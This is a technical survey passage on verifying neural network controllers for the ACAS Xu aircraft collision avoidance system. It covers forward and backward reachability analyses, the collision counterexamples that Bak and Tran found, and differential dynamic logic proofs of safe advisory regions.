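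### Five advisories and five networks

The ACAS Xu networks select one of five advisories, whereas the networks in many control problems output a number, such as a steering angle, that is similar for nearby states. Two almost identical states in ACAS Xu can therefore get "strong left" and "strong right". A tool that covered both advisories with a single range of turn rates, from −3 to 3 degrees per second, would also include flying straight ahead, which may be the one action that leads to an NMAC.

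The tool must therefore follow a separate set for each possible advisory. Each advisory also determines which network runs next. Aircraft at the same altitude use only five of the 45 prototype networks.

The number of sets can become unmanageable if the tool doesn't record which advisory produced which set. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* (Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which every set allows two advisories. If the tool combines every set with every advisory in use, the number of sets soon grows fivefold at each step and reaches 781,250 at the tenth. Pairing each set only with its own advisories doubles the number at each step, which gives 512 sets at the tenth.

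Exact cutting helps further. In the star example, advisory A applies only to states with $x_2 \le \tfrac23$, so the tool can follow A from that part of the square and B from the rest. Each cut makes the pieces smaller, so the next decision boundary is less likely to run through any one of them. Linear approximations of the square root and arctangent are also more accurate on small pieces.

### Proofs for the prototype networks

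Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, analysed the five same-altitude networks in encounters with an intruder that had just come within sensor range. The intruder could start anywhere on a circle of radius 8,000 ft around the ownship, with any heading that pointed into the circle. It flew in a straight line at 600 ft/s, and the ownship flew at 700 ft/s. An encounter ended when the intruder left the circle, and the analysis covered 20 seconds.

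They combined validated simulation for the flight dynamics with abstract interpretation for the networks. Validated simulation solves the equations of motion with guaranteed error bounds, so it encloses every position during each second, including those between decisions. Abstract interpretation is a family of methods that propagates over-approximated sets through a program. Their model also accounts for computing time by having each advisory take effect one second after the measurement it is based on.

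According to Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, the method proved only 75% of the starting set's area safe for intruders approaching from the side, and those approaches took 10 to 100 times as long to analyse as the others. The remaining quarter may contain real NMACs, or the proof may have failed there only because of over-approximation. The starting set also leaves out an important encounter, in which the intruder is directly ahead and flying the same way, because the intruder's heading points out of the circle. At these speeds the ownship would catch up with it at 100 ft/s, but would take 75 seconds to come within 500 ft, well beyond the 20 seconds analysed.

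Manzanas Lopez and colleagues chose ten narrower problems. In each, the aircraft begin at the same altitude, on or near a collision course. If neither turns, they are closest after about 100 seconds in eight of the cases and after more than six minutes in cases 3 and 5.

| Case | Encounter | Initial distance (ft) | Ownship speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | intruder abeam on the left | 43,736 | 955 | 1,050 |
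| 2 | intruder overtaking from behind | 43,736 | 463 | 900 |
| 3 | intruder gaining from behind on the right | 43,736 | 100 | 200 |
| 4 | intruder gaining from behind on the left | 43,736 | 205 | 600 |
| 5 | intruder ahead on the left, closing | 43,736 | 362 | 300 |
| 6 | intruder abeam on the right | 43,736 | 609 | 750 |
| 7 | both fast, intruder ahead on the right | 87,472 | 1,146 | 1,145 |
| 8 | intruder ahead on the right, closing | 43,736 | 636 | 450 |
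| 9 | ownship overtaking the intruder | 43,736 | 497 | 60 |
| 10 | head-on | 120,000 | 600 | 600 |

Only case 10 has the aircraft flying in opposite directions. Air traffic rules assign different altitudes to eastbound and westbound flights, which normally keeps opposing aircraft at least 1,000 ft apart vertically.

*Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties* (2021) first presented these cases. Its NNV analysis covered an uncertainty of only 100 ft in each direction in the ownship's position, and started partway through the flight to save time. In case 2, uncertainty along both axes made the sets split until the computer ran out of memory, so the researchers allowed it along only one axis. With nnenum, they covered starting positions up to 5,000 ft to either side and 200 ft forwards or backwards.

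By 2023, both tools covered the larger area and found no NMAC in any of the ten cases. The aircraft stayed much more than 500 ft apart. nnenum averaged 172 seconds per case, roughly 800 times faster than NNV, which averaged about 39 hours. The researchers had to divide the starting area for NNV in advance, while nnenum divided sets only when necessary. NNV also carried the distance and angles as three extra variables in the equations of motion, whereas nnenum ran simulations inside each small set and fitted a linear formula to the results.

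That shortcut weakens nnenum's result because the fitted formula is an approximation. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues support the formula by showing that the computed sets look like simulated flights, but they don't describe a bound on its error. NNV's sets are over-approximations, so its proofs don't depend on the fit.

Even two correct tools may not be analysing the same system. In cases 2 and 10, NNV and nnenum gave different advisories at one step. In 1,000 random simulations of each case with each tool's version of the model, the ownship's sideways position in case 2 differed by 243 ft on average and by up to 1,100 ft. The researchers suggest that different equation solvers or slightly different plant models might be responsible.

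The ten proofs also assume a decision every two seconds, whereas ACAS Xu makes one every second. More importantly, each proof covers one ownship speed, one intruder speed and one relative heading, so only two of a prototype network's five inputs, distance and direction, vary at the start. The proofs are therefore consistent with the backward search by Bak and Tran, who found NMACs with the same networks from other starting states.

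### How far the benchmarks are from the full problem

Sheikhi and Bak proposed a series of benchmarks that lead up to the full problem. In all of them, the ownship starts by flying straight and the intruder is 60,760 to 63,160 ft away. Each benchmark varies some of the remaining quantities. They ran a million simulations of each. The figures below are their collision percentages converted to NMACs per million runs.

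| Benchmark | What varies | Same altitude, straight intruder | Same altitude, worst constant turn by intruder | Starting $\tau$ over 25 s, straight intruder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | position | 2,333 | 10,607 | 0 |
| T2 | both speeds | 5,963 | 9,920 | 0 |
| T3 | heading | 2,258 | 21,898 | 0 |
| T4 | position, heading | 687 | 4,414 | 3 |
| T5 | position, intruder speed | 258 | 2,597 | 5 |
| T6 | both speeds, heading | 22 | 1,680 | 0 |
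| T7 | position, both speeds | 4 | 940 | 0 |
| T8 | all of these | 8 | 599 | 0 |

Here "position" means the intruder's starting position. These figures are not estimates of risk in real traffic, because most randomly placed intruders never come near the ownship. The figures for T1 and T3 are high partly because the ownship's speed was held at about 110 ft/s, and a turn moves a slow aircraft sideways less than a fast one.

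Sheikhi and Bak judged T8 too hard for the verification tools of 2023, but their simulations show that it is false at equal altitude, since eight runs ended in an NMAC. The same is true of the other seven benchmarks. The remaining task is to determine which parts of each range are safe, which is harder than finding one flight that ends in an NMAC. Six of the eight benchmarks produced no NMAC when $\tau$ started above 25 seconds, so they could still be true in that range.

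They also suggest harder versions, with position errors of 100 ft, turn rates that vary by 0.2 degrees per second, or a delay of up to a quarter of a second before a turn begins. Their code includes a more realistic plant model, an F-16 simulation with 16 state variables per aircraft.

### ARCH-COMP, CLIPPER and FABRIC

ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition for tools that verify continuous and hybrid systems, and one of its categories covers neural network control. The category's 12 benchmarks in 2025 included a cruise control system, a pendulum, a quadrotor and a docking spacecraft, but not ACAS Xu. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) tested a new tool, CLIPPER, on all 12.

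CLIPPER treats the whole flight as one calculation, with a copy of the network and the dynamics for every time step. Its quick mode computes a box for each step and drops the links between steps, as in the second numerical column of the earlier example. If the boxes are too loose, CLIPPER calculates linear bounds that express later states in terms of the starting state. If those are also inconclusive, it uses branch-and-bound. Solvers for single networks split the input range or a neuron, and CLIPPER can also split the range of a state partway through the flight. It picks the split that it estimates would tighten the result most.

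Four of the 12 specifications are false. The other eight are below, with times in seconds and a dash where the tool reached no conclusion.

| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden layers of the network | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 of 20 neurons | 0.5 | 60.4 |
| Cart with rotating actuator (TORA) | 4 | 3 of 100 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 1 of 500 | 79.1 | 13.3 |
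| Attitude control | 6 | 3 of 64 | 3.5 | – |
| Robot navigation, standard network | 4 | 2 of 64 | 865.1 | 265.1 |
| Robot navigation, robust network | 4 | 2 of 64 | 105.5 | 7.4 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 of 256 | – | – |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 of 64 | – | – |

CLIPPER proved six of the eight, and no other tool in the comparison proved either of the other two. It was slower than CORA on the car and the robot. The researchers attribute this to the wrapping effect, because these vehicles turn and CLIPPER reports its sets as axis-aligned boxes, while CORA uses zonotopes. Aircraft that avoid each other by turning would cause the same problem.

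The networks were easier to handle than the dynamics in these problems. CLIPPER never split a neuron, because most of the error came from the dynamics. On the first pass through the car problem, only seven of the 500 neurons could switch. A prototype ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so its size alone is no obstacle. But CLIPPER is built for a single network that outputs a control value, whereas an ACAS Xu network selects an advisory, which then determines the next network to use. The results also cover only discrete time steps, not the motion between them.

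Another way to limit the error is to carry sets forward for fewer steps. FABRIC, a method from *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026), stops the forward calculation early and covers the last few steps by working backwards. To prove that a system avoids a collision, it computes an over-approximation of the states that could lead to a collision within those last steps. If none of the forward sets contains an unsafe state and the last one does not overlap the backward set, the system is safe for the whole period.

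For the car model, FABRIC ran 47 steps forwards and three backwards. With the largest network, forward analysis alone took 2,928 seconds to prove that the car avoided the unsafe states and reached its goal. FABRIC took 409 seconds to prove the first and another 385 to prove the second, so it was about 3.7 times as fast overall. It was slower than forward analysis on the simple cart problem and gave mixed results for attitude control. These systems have four to six state variables. The researchers tested networks with half as many, just as many and twice as many neurons as the competition's, but did not test ACAS Xu.

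### Hamilton-Jacobi verification with uncertain measurements

The methods above mostly assume that the network receives the exact state. Lin and colleagues allow for measurement error by giving every state a value:

$$V(x,t) = \min_{\text{errors}}\; \min_{t \le s \le T} \ell(x(s))$$

Here $\ell$ is the distance from the nearest failure, such as an obstacle, and is zero or negative once a failure has occurred. $V(x,t)$ is the smallest value of $\ell$ at any time up to $T$ if the measurement errors are as harmful as their limits allow. A positive $V(x,t)$ means the system stays safe.

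The Hamilton-Jacobi equation describes how $V$ changes over time, and a program solves it on a grid, working back from the end of the period. For a network controller, α,β-CROWN first finds the range of commands the network could give at each grid point for any allowed error. The program then assumes the worst command in that range. The program avoids the growth that affected NNV because it stores a value at every grid point and never wraps a moving set in a box, but the grid introduces some numerical approximation.

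In one test, an aircraft followed a taxiway centreline using position estimates from camera images. The method showed that the aircraft would stay on the runway for 20 seconds with errors up to the size seen in 99.68% of the test images. In another test, a rover drove around obstacles in the dark with a position error that grew every second. The researchers also simulated 10,000 random drives from every grid point, using the original controller that the rover's network imitated. The simulations missed many of the unsafe starting points that the calculation found, because random errors rarely combine in the most harmful way.

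Both vehicles have three state variables, and neither test involves ACAS Xu. With 100 points per variable, a grid over three variables has a million points. A grid over the five inputs of a prototype network has ten billion, and including $\tau$ or the previous advisory would make it larger still.

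## Searching backward from collisions

None of the forward analyses covers the full range of speeds and headings that the prototype networks handle. Bak and Tran tried to cover it all by working backward from the states in which an NMAC is happening. They worked out where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, and repeated this step until either no earlier states remained or the aircraft were far enough apart for an encounter to begin. This leaves less to search because an intruder can be anywhere within 60,760 ft of the ownship, but must be within 500 ft for an NMAC. The larger circle has nearly 15,000 times the area of the smaller one.

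Working backward can also avoid false alarms. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) illustrates this with a robot whose possible paths branch. A forward set that encloses every branch may also cover an obstacle that no path touches, in which case the analysis cannot prove that the robot is safe. If a set computed backward from the obstacle contains no starting state, the robot is safe.

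Searching backward is difficult because a neural network generally has no inverse, so its output doesn't determine its input (Rober, Everett and How, 2022, *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*). *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) still reports that no scalable algorithm solves for the backward set directly, and computes a box around it. Bak and Tran avoid this problem by reversing only the flight dynamics and always running their networks forwards.

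### Favourable assumptions

In the model, the system knows the exact state. The ownship starts each turn the instant the advisory arrives and turns at exactly the stated rate. The intruder flies straight, and neither aircraft changes speed. Either the two stay at the same altitude, so that $\tau$ is always zero, or $\tau$ counts down by one each second until they lose vertical separation. Every encounter begins with the intruder more than 60,760 ft away. An NMAC is a state with $\tau = 0$ and a distance under 500 ft, and the model checks for one only once a second, when the next advisory is due.

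These conditions make the controller's task easier, so a collision found under them can't have been caused by a bad sensor, a slow autopilot or a hostile intruder. They also mean that a proof covers less of what happens in real flight.

### One second in reverse

With the advisory fixed, one second of flight is a linear map. If the ownship turns at $u$ radians per second and ends the second at position $x'$ with velocity components $v_x'$ and $v_y'$, it began with

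$$v_x = v_x'\cos u + v_y'\sin u, \qquad x = x' - \frac{\sin u}{u}\,v_x' - \frac{1-\cos u}{u}\,v_y'$$

and similar equations give $y$ and $v_y$. For "clear of conflict", where $u = 0$, the velocity stays the same and $x = x' - v_x'$. For each advisory, every state therefore has exactly one predecessor. A set bounded by flat faces stays a set bounded by flat faces, so reversing the motion adds no error however many seconds the calculation covers.

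Bak and Tran also rotate the map so that the intruder always flies along the $x$-axis. This loses no generality and leaves six variables: two for the ownship's position, two for its velocity, and one each for the intruder's position and speed.

### Rounding the state

Reversing the motion shows where the aircraft would have been if the system had issued a given advisory, but not whether the system would have issued it. To determine that for infinitely many states, Bak and Tran round the state to a finite grid before the network receives it, a technique called state quantization. *Verifying Low dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, by Jia and Rinard (2021), had used the same idea to check open-loop properties of the ACAS Xu networks by listing every possible input.

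The rounded state consists of five whole numbers: two for the components of the distance between the aircraft, one for the ownship's heading and two for the speeds. On a 250 ft grid, for example, any separation along the $x$-axis between 1,000 and 1,250 ft becomes 1,125 ft. The program calculates the network's distance and angle inputs from the rounded values and runs the network once. The result applies to every state in that grid cell.

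Julian and Kochenderfer's grid method may allow several advisories in one cell, whereas rounding in the quantized system gives each network only one advisory per cell. Rounding also makes the quantized system a slightly different controller from the original.

### The search

The program divides the collision states into blocks and treats each one separately:

1. Take a block, together with the advisory in force during its final second.
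2. Run the whole block back one second under that advisory.
3. List the grid points to which the resulting states could round.
4. At each grid point, run the network and see whether it would have issued that advisory. The choice of network depends on the advisory before that, so the program tries all five possibilities.
5. Drop the grid points that give a different advisory. Return to step 2 with the states that remain, now using the earlier advisory.
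6. If a remaining grid cell lies entirely beyond 60,760 ft, report an unsafe path. If no states remain anywhere, the block is safe.

If every grid point in step 4 gives the right advisory, the program keeps the set whole. Otherwise, it splits the set. In Bak and Tran's illustration, a set touches nine grid points, eight of which give the right advisory, so the search continues with eight separate pieces.

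The first attempt used a coarse grid of 500 ft, 100 ft/s and 1.5 degrees. The number of blocks is the product of six counts.

| Quantity | Number of parts |
|---|---|
| squares covering the 500 ft circle | 4 |
| bands of ownship speed, 100 to 1,200 ft/s | 11 |
| bands of intruder speed, 0 to 1,200 ft/s | 12 |
| bands of ownship heading | 240 |
| final advisory | 5 |
| $\tau$ fixed at zero, or counting down | 2 |
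| **blocks in total** | **1,267,200** |

The blocks don't depend on each other, so many processors can work on them at once. The program also skips most of the state space, because it runs the networks only at points from which a collision might follow. A 250 ft grid with 50 ft/s speed bands over the networks' full range would have about 30 billion points, before counting previous advisories and values of $\tau$.

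### What the two theorems say

Bak and Tran prove that the search is sound, meaning that if it finds every block safe, the quantized closed-loop system is safe. Suppose some flight went from a starting state to a collision. Its final state would be in one of the blocks, since the blocks cover every collision state. The state one second earlier would be in the reversed set, and its grid point would have given the right advisory, so step 5 would have kept it. The same holds for every earlier second, so the search would have reached the starting state and reported it.

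The completeness theorem is that if the program repeats the search on finer and finer grids, it will eventually either prove that the quantized system is safe or find a flight in which the original, unrounded system has a collision.

The proof mainly concerns systems that are "robustly unsafe", where a small ball of starting states all receive the same sequence of advisories and all end in a collision. The state changes by an invertible linear map each second, and therefore over the whole flight, so the ball still has volume when it reaches the collision states. Once the grid is fine enough, an entire block fits inside that volume, and any flight traced back from that block is one that really ends in a collision. For systems that are unsafe but not robustly so, the proof relies on the fact that a computer's 32-bit numbers form a finite grid, but nobody could refine the whole state space that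 far in practice.

The two outcomes in this theorem don't exclude each other. A quantized system can be safe while the original has a collision, and the process would then stop at the proof of safety without finding the collision. The method is therefore complete in a weaker sense than a solver that determines whether a network has a property. It can show that the original system is unsafe, but not that it is safe.

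Counterexamples don't have this limitation. When the search reaches a starting state, the program picks a point well inside the unsafe starting set and replays the flight with the original networks. If the replay ends in an NMAC, the collision is real under the model. Otherwise, the program halves the grid spacings in turn and searches again.

### Four collisions

The coarse search usually took less than a minute to find an unsafe path, and replays on the original networks confirmed real collisions. Bak and Tran give details of four flights, two from this search and two from later searches over restricted speeds. The last two columns below, which are not from their paper, show the results of applying the same equations of motion to a different choice of advisory.

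| Flight | Ownship speed | Intruder speed | Distance at final check | Alternative | Closest distance with the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate turn | 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | 309 ft | "strong right" from the first turn onwards | about 4,000 ft |
| Tail chase | 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | 254 ft | no turn at all | about 4,250 ft |
| Slow intruder | 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | 471 ft | stay with "weak left" instead of reversing | about 700 ft |
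| Fast ownship | 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | 498.5 ft | no turn after $\tau$ falls to 7 s | about 640 ft |

In the first flight, the system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes within 60,760 ft, but the aircraft still collide 56 seconds later. Bak and Tran suggest that the networks may need a longer range or an explicit "do not turn" advisory. But flying straight would have left the aircraft about 493 ft apart, 7 ft short of the limit. A simpler fault seems to be that the system chose "weak right" when it could have chosen "strong right", and kept giving "weak right" for 36 seconds.

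The tail chase is more worrying because the aircraft would not have collided without a collision avoidance system. The intruder comes from behind and to the left, on a track that crosses behind the ownship and passes it on the right. The ownship is already clear of that track. With the intruder still 54,540 ft away, the system commands a weak right turn. It keeps the ownship turning right, sometimes harder, for the rest of the flight, which brings it back into the intruder's path. Such systems are usually judged by comparing the number of NMACs with and without them over many simulated encounters. Bak and Tran use this flight to criticise that measure, because a system can do well on it and still cause collisions.

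The slow-intruder flight, described earlier, lasts 159 seconds and includes a jump in the intruder's direction from one end of its range to the other. For the first 55 seconds, well before the jump, the intruder's direction barely changes, from −42.75 to −42.70 degrees, while the distance falls from 60,960 to 35,436 ft. A constant direction and a shrinking distance mean a collision course, but the system gives "clear of conflict" throughout this period. The left turn that follows would have avoided a collision by a small margin, but the reversal to "strong right" at the jump eliminates that margin.

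### Where the proof succeeds

Many of the unsafe flights had a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran asked whether the system is safe when the ownship is fast. They limited its speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s and allowed the intruder its full range of speeds. The collision states were divided into 3.7 million blocks on a finer grid of 250 ft, 50 ft/s and 1.5 degrees. The search found all of them safe in about 32 minutes on a rented machine with 128 virtual processors. No block took longer than 63 seconds.

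This proof covered every heading and intruder speed in the networks' range, which none of the forward analyses of the prototype networks had done. But it applies to the quantized system and to an unusual part of the range, because most unmanned aircraft fly far below the speed of sound (about 1,116 ft/s at sea level).

The proof failed for ownship speeds of 950 to 1,000 ft/s, where the quantized system was safe when the aircraft shared an altitude but not when $\tau$ was counting down. Refining the grid led to the flight at 964.1 ft/s, in which $\tau$ starts at 75 seconds. The system changes "weak right" to "strong right" when the aircraft are 2,306 ft apart and the intruder is behind on the right. When they lose vertical separation, they are 498.5 ft apart, 1.5 ft inside the 500 ft limit for an NMAC. Bak and Tran remark that the system could apparently have avoided the collision by no longer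 advising a right turn in the last few seconds, and the figure in the table supports them.

Limiting the intruder's speed instead did not lead to a proof. The search found the flight with the intruder at 390 ft/s. Random simulation also finds collisions in this system, but rarely at such extreme combinations of speeds.

### Comparison with the grid method

Bak and Tran also ran their search with the fixed speeds from Julian and Kochenderfer's HorizontalCAS proof. The search proved all 38,400 blocks safe in 60.6 seconds, while the HorizontalCAS analysis took 227 CPU-hours.

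Those two figures are not directly comparable. With 128 virtual processors, 60.6 seconds is up to 2.2 processor-hours, so the reduction in computation is nearer 100-fold than the 13,000-fold difference in the raw times. The processors and the networks also differed. The difference in networks favours the backward search, since the prototype networks have more layers and twice as many neurons per layer.

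The results also guarantee different things. Julian and Kochenderfer's proof applies to the networks as they are, without rounding, and their method can allow for inexact turns, sensor error and late pilots, though it often fails when it does. The backward search assumes that none of these occur, but when the system is unsafe, it can produce a real collision rather than one that may be spurious.

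The method is fast largely because these networks have few inputs. Each extra variable multiplies the number of blocks and grid points, and Sheikhi and Bak acknowledge that quantization may not work for controllers with more inputs. Network size matters much less, because the program only has to run the network. This also avoids the rounding errors of a network verifier, although the program still relies on numerical linear programming to handle the sets of states.

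### Between one check and the next

A collision found by this method is certain under the model, but a proof can miss a collision that happens between two checks. The proof for fast ownships includes speeds of 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s, at which two aircraft flying head-on close by 2,200 ft every second. If they are on course to meet exactly, the intruder crosses the full 1,000 ft width of the collision circle in 0.45 seconds, so it can enter and leave between checks.

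The problem is smaller at the HorizontalCAS speeds. If two aircraft are at least 500 ft apart at every check, they can't get closer than about 307 ft between checks, though that could still be an NMAC. Julian and Kochenderfer's own proof has a large enough margin to avoid this problem.

A collision between checks would often have a similar counterpart at a whole second, when the search checks for collisions. If the intruder had started a few hundred feet further along or further back, and the system had issued the same advisories, the aircraft would have collided at a check and the search would have found the collision. But a small shift in starting position can also change the advisories, so an undetected collision is less likely but still possible.

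A larger target would let the search catch every NMAC that occurs between checks. No state is more than half a second from a check, and at the highest closing speed of 2,400 ft/s the distance can change by at most 1,200 ft in that time, so it would be enough to start from every state within 1,700 ft. The search would then have more than eleven times the area to cover, and some of the flights it found would be harmless.

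ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, note that a controller that acts more often usually performs better but is harder to verify, since each decision adds error to the analysis. They developed a method for verifying a controller that acts continuously. It replaces the network, region by region, with a linear formula plus an allowance for the difference between the formula and the network, so that ordinary reachability tools can follow the motion continuously. They tested it on an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi, not on collision avoidance. ACAS Xu decides once a second, so its verification must cover the motion between decisions but doesn't need to model a controller that acts continuously.

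### What "unsafe" means here

Bak and Tran call the system unsafe because at least one collision can occur in their model. This definition does not account for how often collisions would occur, and the lookup table's designers never claimed to rule them out. An encounter between an ownship at 114 ft/s and an intruder behind it at 1,100 ft/s is also uncommon.

A fair assessment of the controller also depends on whether anything could have prevented the collision. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* uses the term "controllable region" for the part of the state space in which safety is worth trying to prove. Outside it, no choice of advisory is sure to help. Counting a collision against the networks would be unreasonable, for example, if a faster intruder forced it by chasing the ownship.

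In all four published collisions, the intruder flies straight and an available advisory would have kept the aircraft apart. The ownship also generally has enough time to turn away. Even the fastest intruder needs nearly 47 seconds to reach the slowest ownship from 60,760 ft. In that time, an ownship flying at 100 ft/s and holding a strong turn ends up about 3,400 ft to one side of its original path, and about as far short of where it would have been if it had flown straight. This suggests that few of the collisions were unavoidable, though it doesn't prove that every encounter in the model is avoidable.

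It is harder to say whether the networks or the lookup table caused the collisions. Bak and Tran did not test the same encounters with the table, and the networks' training data are not public, according to *Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation* (2023). *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about the networks' accuracy by comparing five of the prototype networks with a set of ACAS Xu tables. The networks matched the tables in 92 to 99% of states where the tables gave "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70% of states where the tables gave a turn advisory.

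This would largely explain the collisions if the networks had learned from those tables, but they probably had not. Boniol and colleagues describe five tables with nearly 90 million states each, or about 450 million in all, while the table behind the original compression work had 120 million. Some of the disagreement may come from changes between versions. Four of the ten standard properties also fail in at least one of the newer tables. None of these comparisons follows an aircraft through an encounter.

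The full ACAS Xu can also order a climb or a descent, which might have resolved some of these encounters. The result therefore concerns a turn-only neural network version of an early prototype. The published title makes that clear by including the words "early prototype", which were missing from the preprint's title. *A Hybrid Partitioning Strategy for Backward Reachability of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) cites the preprint as "Closed-loop ACAS Xu NNCS is unsafe", where NNCS stands for neural network control system.

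### Later work

No published study appears to have retrained the prototype networks to remove these collisions, or disputed them. Researchers do repair the networks, but to satisfy the open-loop properties. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) repairs the 34 networks that violate property 2. Without the original training data, it samples random inputs and treats the original network's scores as correct, except on the counterexamples.

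This kind of repair is unlikely to make the aircraft safer. Property 2 concerns how the networks score "clear of conflict" when a much slower intruder is far away, and none of the four published collisions begins that way. Everywhere else, the repaired network is supposed to behave like the old one, so it would still turn the ownship back into the intruder's path in the tail chase. Repairing the closed loop would require better advice in the states that lead to a collision, and the correct answers would have to come from a source other than the old networks.

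Bak (2024) continues his work on quantization in *CAREER*, a poster for a project funded by the US National Science Foundation. The goal is to make verification practical for neural network control systems with few inputs. The plan is to round the inputs and run the network on large batches of them instead of using a network verifier. The poster also proposes decision diagrams that could store irregular sets of states, such as those left over when only some grid points in a set give the right advisory.

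## Proofs without a time limit from a safe control rule

Researchers can start the search for an invariant from a rule for choosing advisories instead of from the network. They prove that the rule keeps the aircraft apart forever, then check that the network obeys it. The rule, called a control envelope, determines which actions are allowed in each state, and the proof has to hold whichever allowed action the controller picks. Together, the proof and the check cover flights of any length.

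### A car that follows another car

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, by Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, explains the method with adaptive cruise control. A car follows another car that drives at constant speed. Let $p$ be the gap between them, $v$ the rate at which the gap changes (negative while the cars are getting closer), and $a$ the rate at which $v$ changes, so that braking gives a positive $a$. The controller chooses a new $a$ at least once every $T$ seconds, and full braking is $a = B$. The claim to prove is

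$$\text{Init} \rightarrow [(\text{control};\ \text{motion})^*]\; p > 0$$

This formula is in differential dynamic logic, a language for proving properties of systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. The square brackets mean "after every possible run of this program", and the star means the program repeats any number of times. If the formula is true, the cars never touch, however long the trip. Researchers prove such formulas with the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

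The envelope always allows full braking. It allows any other $a$ only if full braking could still prevent a collision after $T$ seconds of that $a$:

$$2B\left(p + vT + \tfrac12 aT^2\right) > (v + aT)^2$$

A further condition covers the case in which the gap closes and opens again within the $T$ seconds.

The inequality comes from the stopping distance. Under full braking, the cars stop getting closer after the gap has shrunk by $v^2/2B$, so they stay apart if $2Bp > v^2$. This is the invariant. Full braking preserves it because

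$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(2Bp - v^2\right) = 2Bv - 2vB = 0$$

and any other allowed action preserves it because the envelope requires it to. (The paper prints $\ge$ in the invariant, but at equality full braking would end with a gap of exactly zero.)

For a network $g$ that chooses the acceleration, the remaining task is to prove

$$\forall p, v:\quad 2Bp > v^2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(p,v) \text{ is allowed in state } (p,v)$$

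Teuber and colleagues use $B = 100$ and $T = 0.1$. Suppose $p = 5$ and $v = -25$. The car needs a gap of 3.125 to stop under full braking, so the state is inside the invariant. If the car coasts for 0.1 seconds, the gap shrinks to 2.5, which is too short to stop in, and a collision is unavoidable. The envelope therefore requires $a$ to be at least about 21.6.

One trained network, with four layers of 64 neurons, made a wrong decision close to this state, and the simulated car crashed. About 3% of this network's inputs led to unsafe actions. The researchers trained it further, starting about 13% of the runs in the unsafe regions, and repeated this once. The new network passed the check in 124 seconds, except at gaps below 0.08, where an emergency brake could take over.

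For comparison, NNV, the star-set tool, took 711 seconds to prove 0.009% of the same states safe for 0.1 seconds of driving. That comparison leaves out the human work of finding the envelope, although the same envelope can be reused for every retrained network. The proof also assumes that the car in front never brakes.

### Safe regions for ACAS X

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, did the first half of this work for the climb and descent advisories of ACAS X. They worked out the positions and speeds at which each advisory is safe, and proved the result in differential dynamic logic. Checking the lookup table directly was impractical. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, gave the table's size as more than 29 million interpolation regions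 in five dimensions, which would mean at least half a trillion cases to check.

Take the advisory "climb at least 1,500 ft/min", which is 25 ft/s. The model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more, about 8 ft/s², until the aircraft reaches that rate. Starting from level flight, the slowest permitted response takes 3.1 seconds to reach 25 ft/s, and after $t$ seconds the ownship has climbed

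$$25t - \frac{25^2}{2 \times 8.04} \approx 25t - 39 \text{ ft}$$

With 10 seconds until loss of horizontal separation, the ownship will climb at least 211 ft. It must pass at least 100 ft above the intruder, so the advisory is safe if a level-flying intruder is no more than about 111 ft above the ownship when the climb starts. With 6 seconds left, the limit is about 11 ft. The real formulas keep quantities such as the pilot's acceleration as symbols, so the proof still holds when the numbers change.

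*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives the safety theorem for the simplest model in this form:

$$(\text{init} \wedge L) \rightarrow [((\text{advisory};\ ?L \,\cup\, \text{skip});\ \text{acc};\ \text{motion})^*]\ \text{nocol}$$

Here $L$ means that the current advisory will stay safe even if no other is issued. In each round, the system either issues a new advisory that satisfies $L$ or keeps the old one. The pilot then chooses an acceleration that complies with the advisory, and the aircraft move. The theorem is that these rounds never lead to a collision.

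Jeannin and colleagues also compared the theorem with the version of ACAS X then in development and found cases where the system's advisory conflicted with the theorem. Some such conflicts may be harmless because the system can change its advisory a few seconds later, so the researchers extended the proof to cover subsequent advisories.

All of this assumed that the intruder flies in a straight line. Cleaveland and colleagues removed that assumption by treating the encounter as a game in which the ownship and the intruder make independent decisions. They proved that the ownship has a winning strategy from any state in the safe region, meaning it can avoid a collision whatever the intruder does within its limits. They proved this first for a single advisory that stays in force forever, then for one that lasts a limited time, and finally for a sequence of advisories.

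The intruder's limits affect the result considerably. If the ownship accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity and the intruder stays level, the ownship gains 100 ft of vertical separation in about 5 seconds. If the intruder also accelerates upwards, at an eighth of gravity, the same gain takes about 7 seconds. The game proofs require the intruder to be less manoeuvrable than the ownship, for the same reason that the grid method failed against an intruder of equal ability.

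### Checking networks against the regions

In 2019, Julian and colleagues replaced the curved boundaries of these regions with straight segments, so that a network verifier could handle them. They used a looser requirement than $L$, which is that the network must never give an unsafeable advisory when a safeable one exists. An advisory is "safeable" if the ownship can follow it for one second, then switch to the strongest climb or descent available, and still avoid the intruder.

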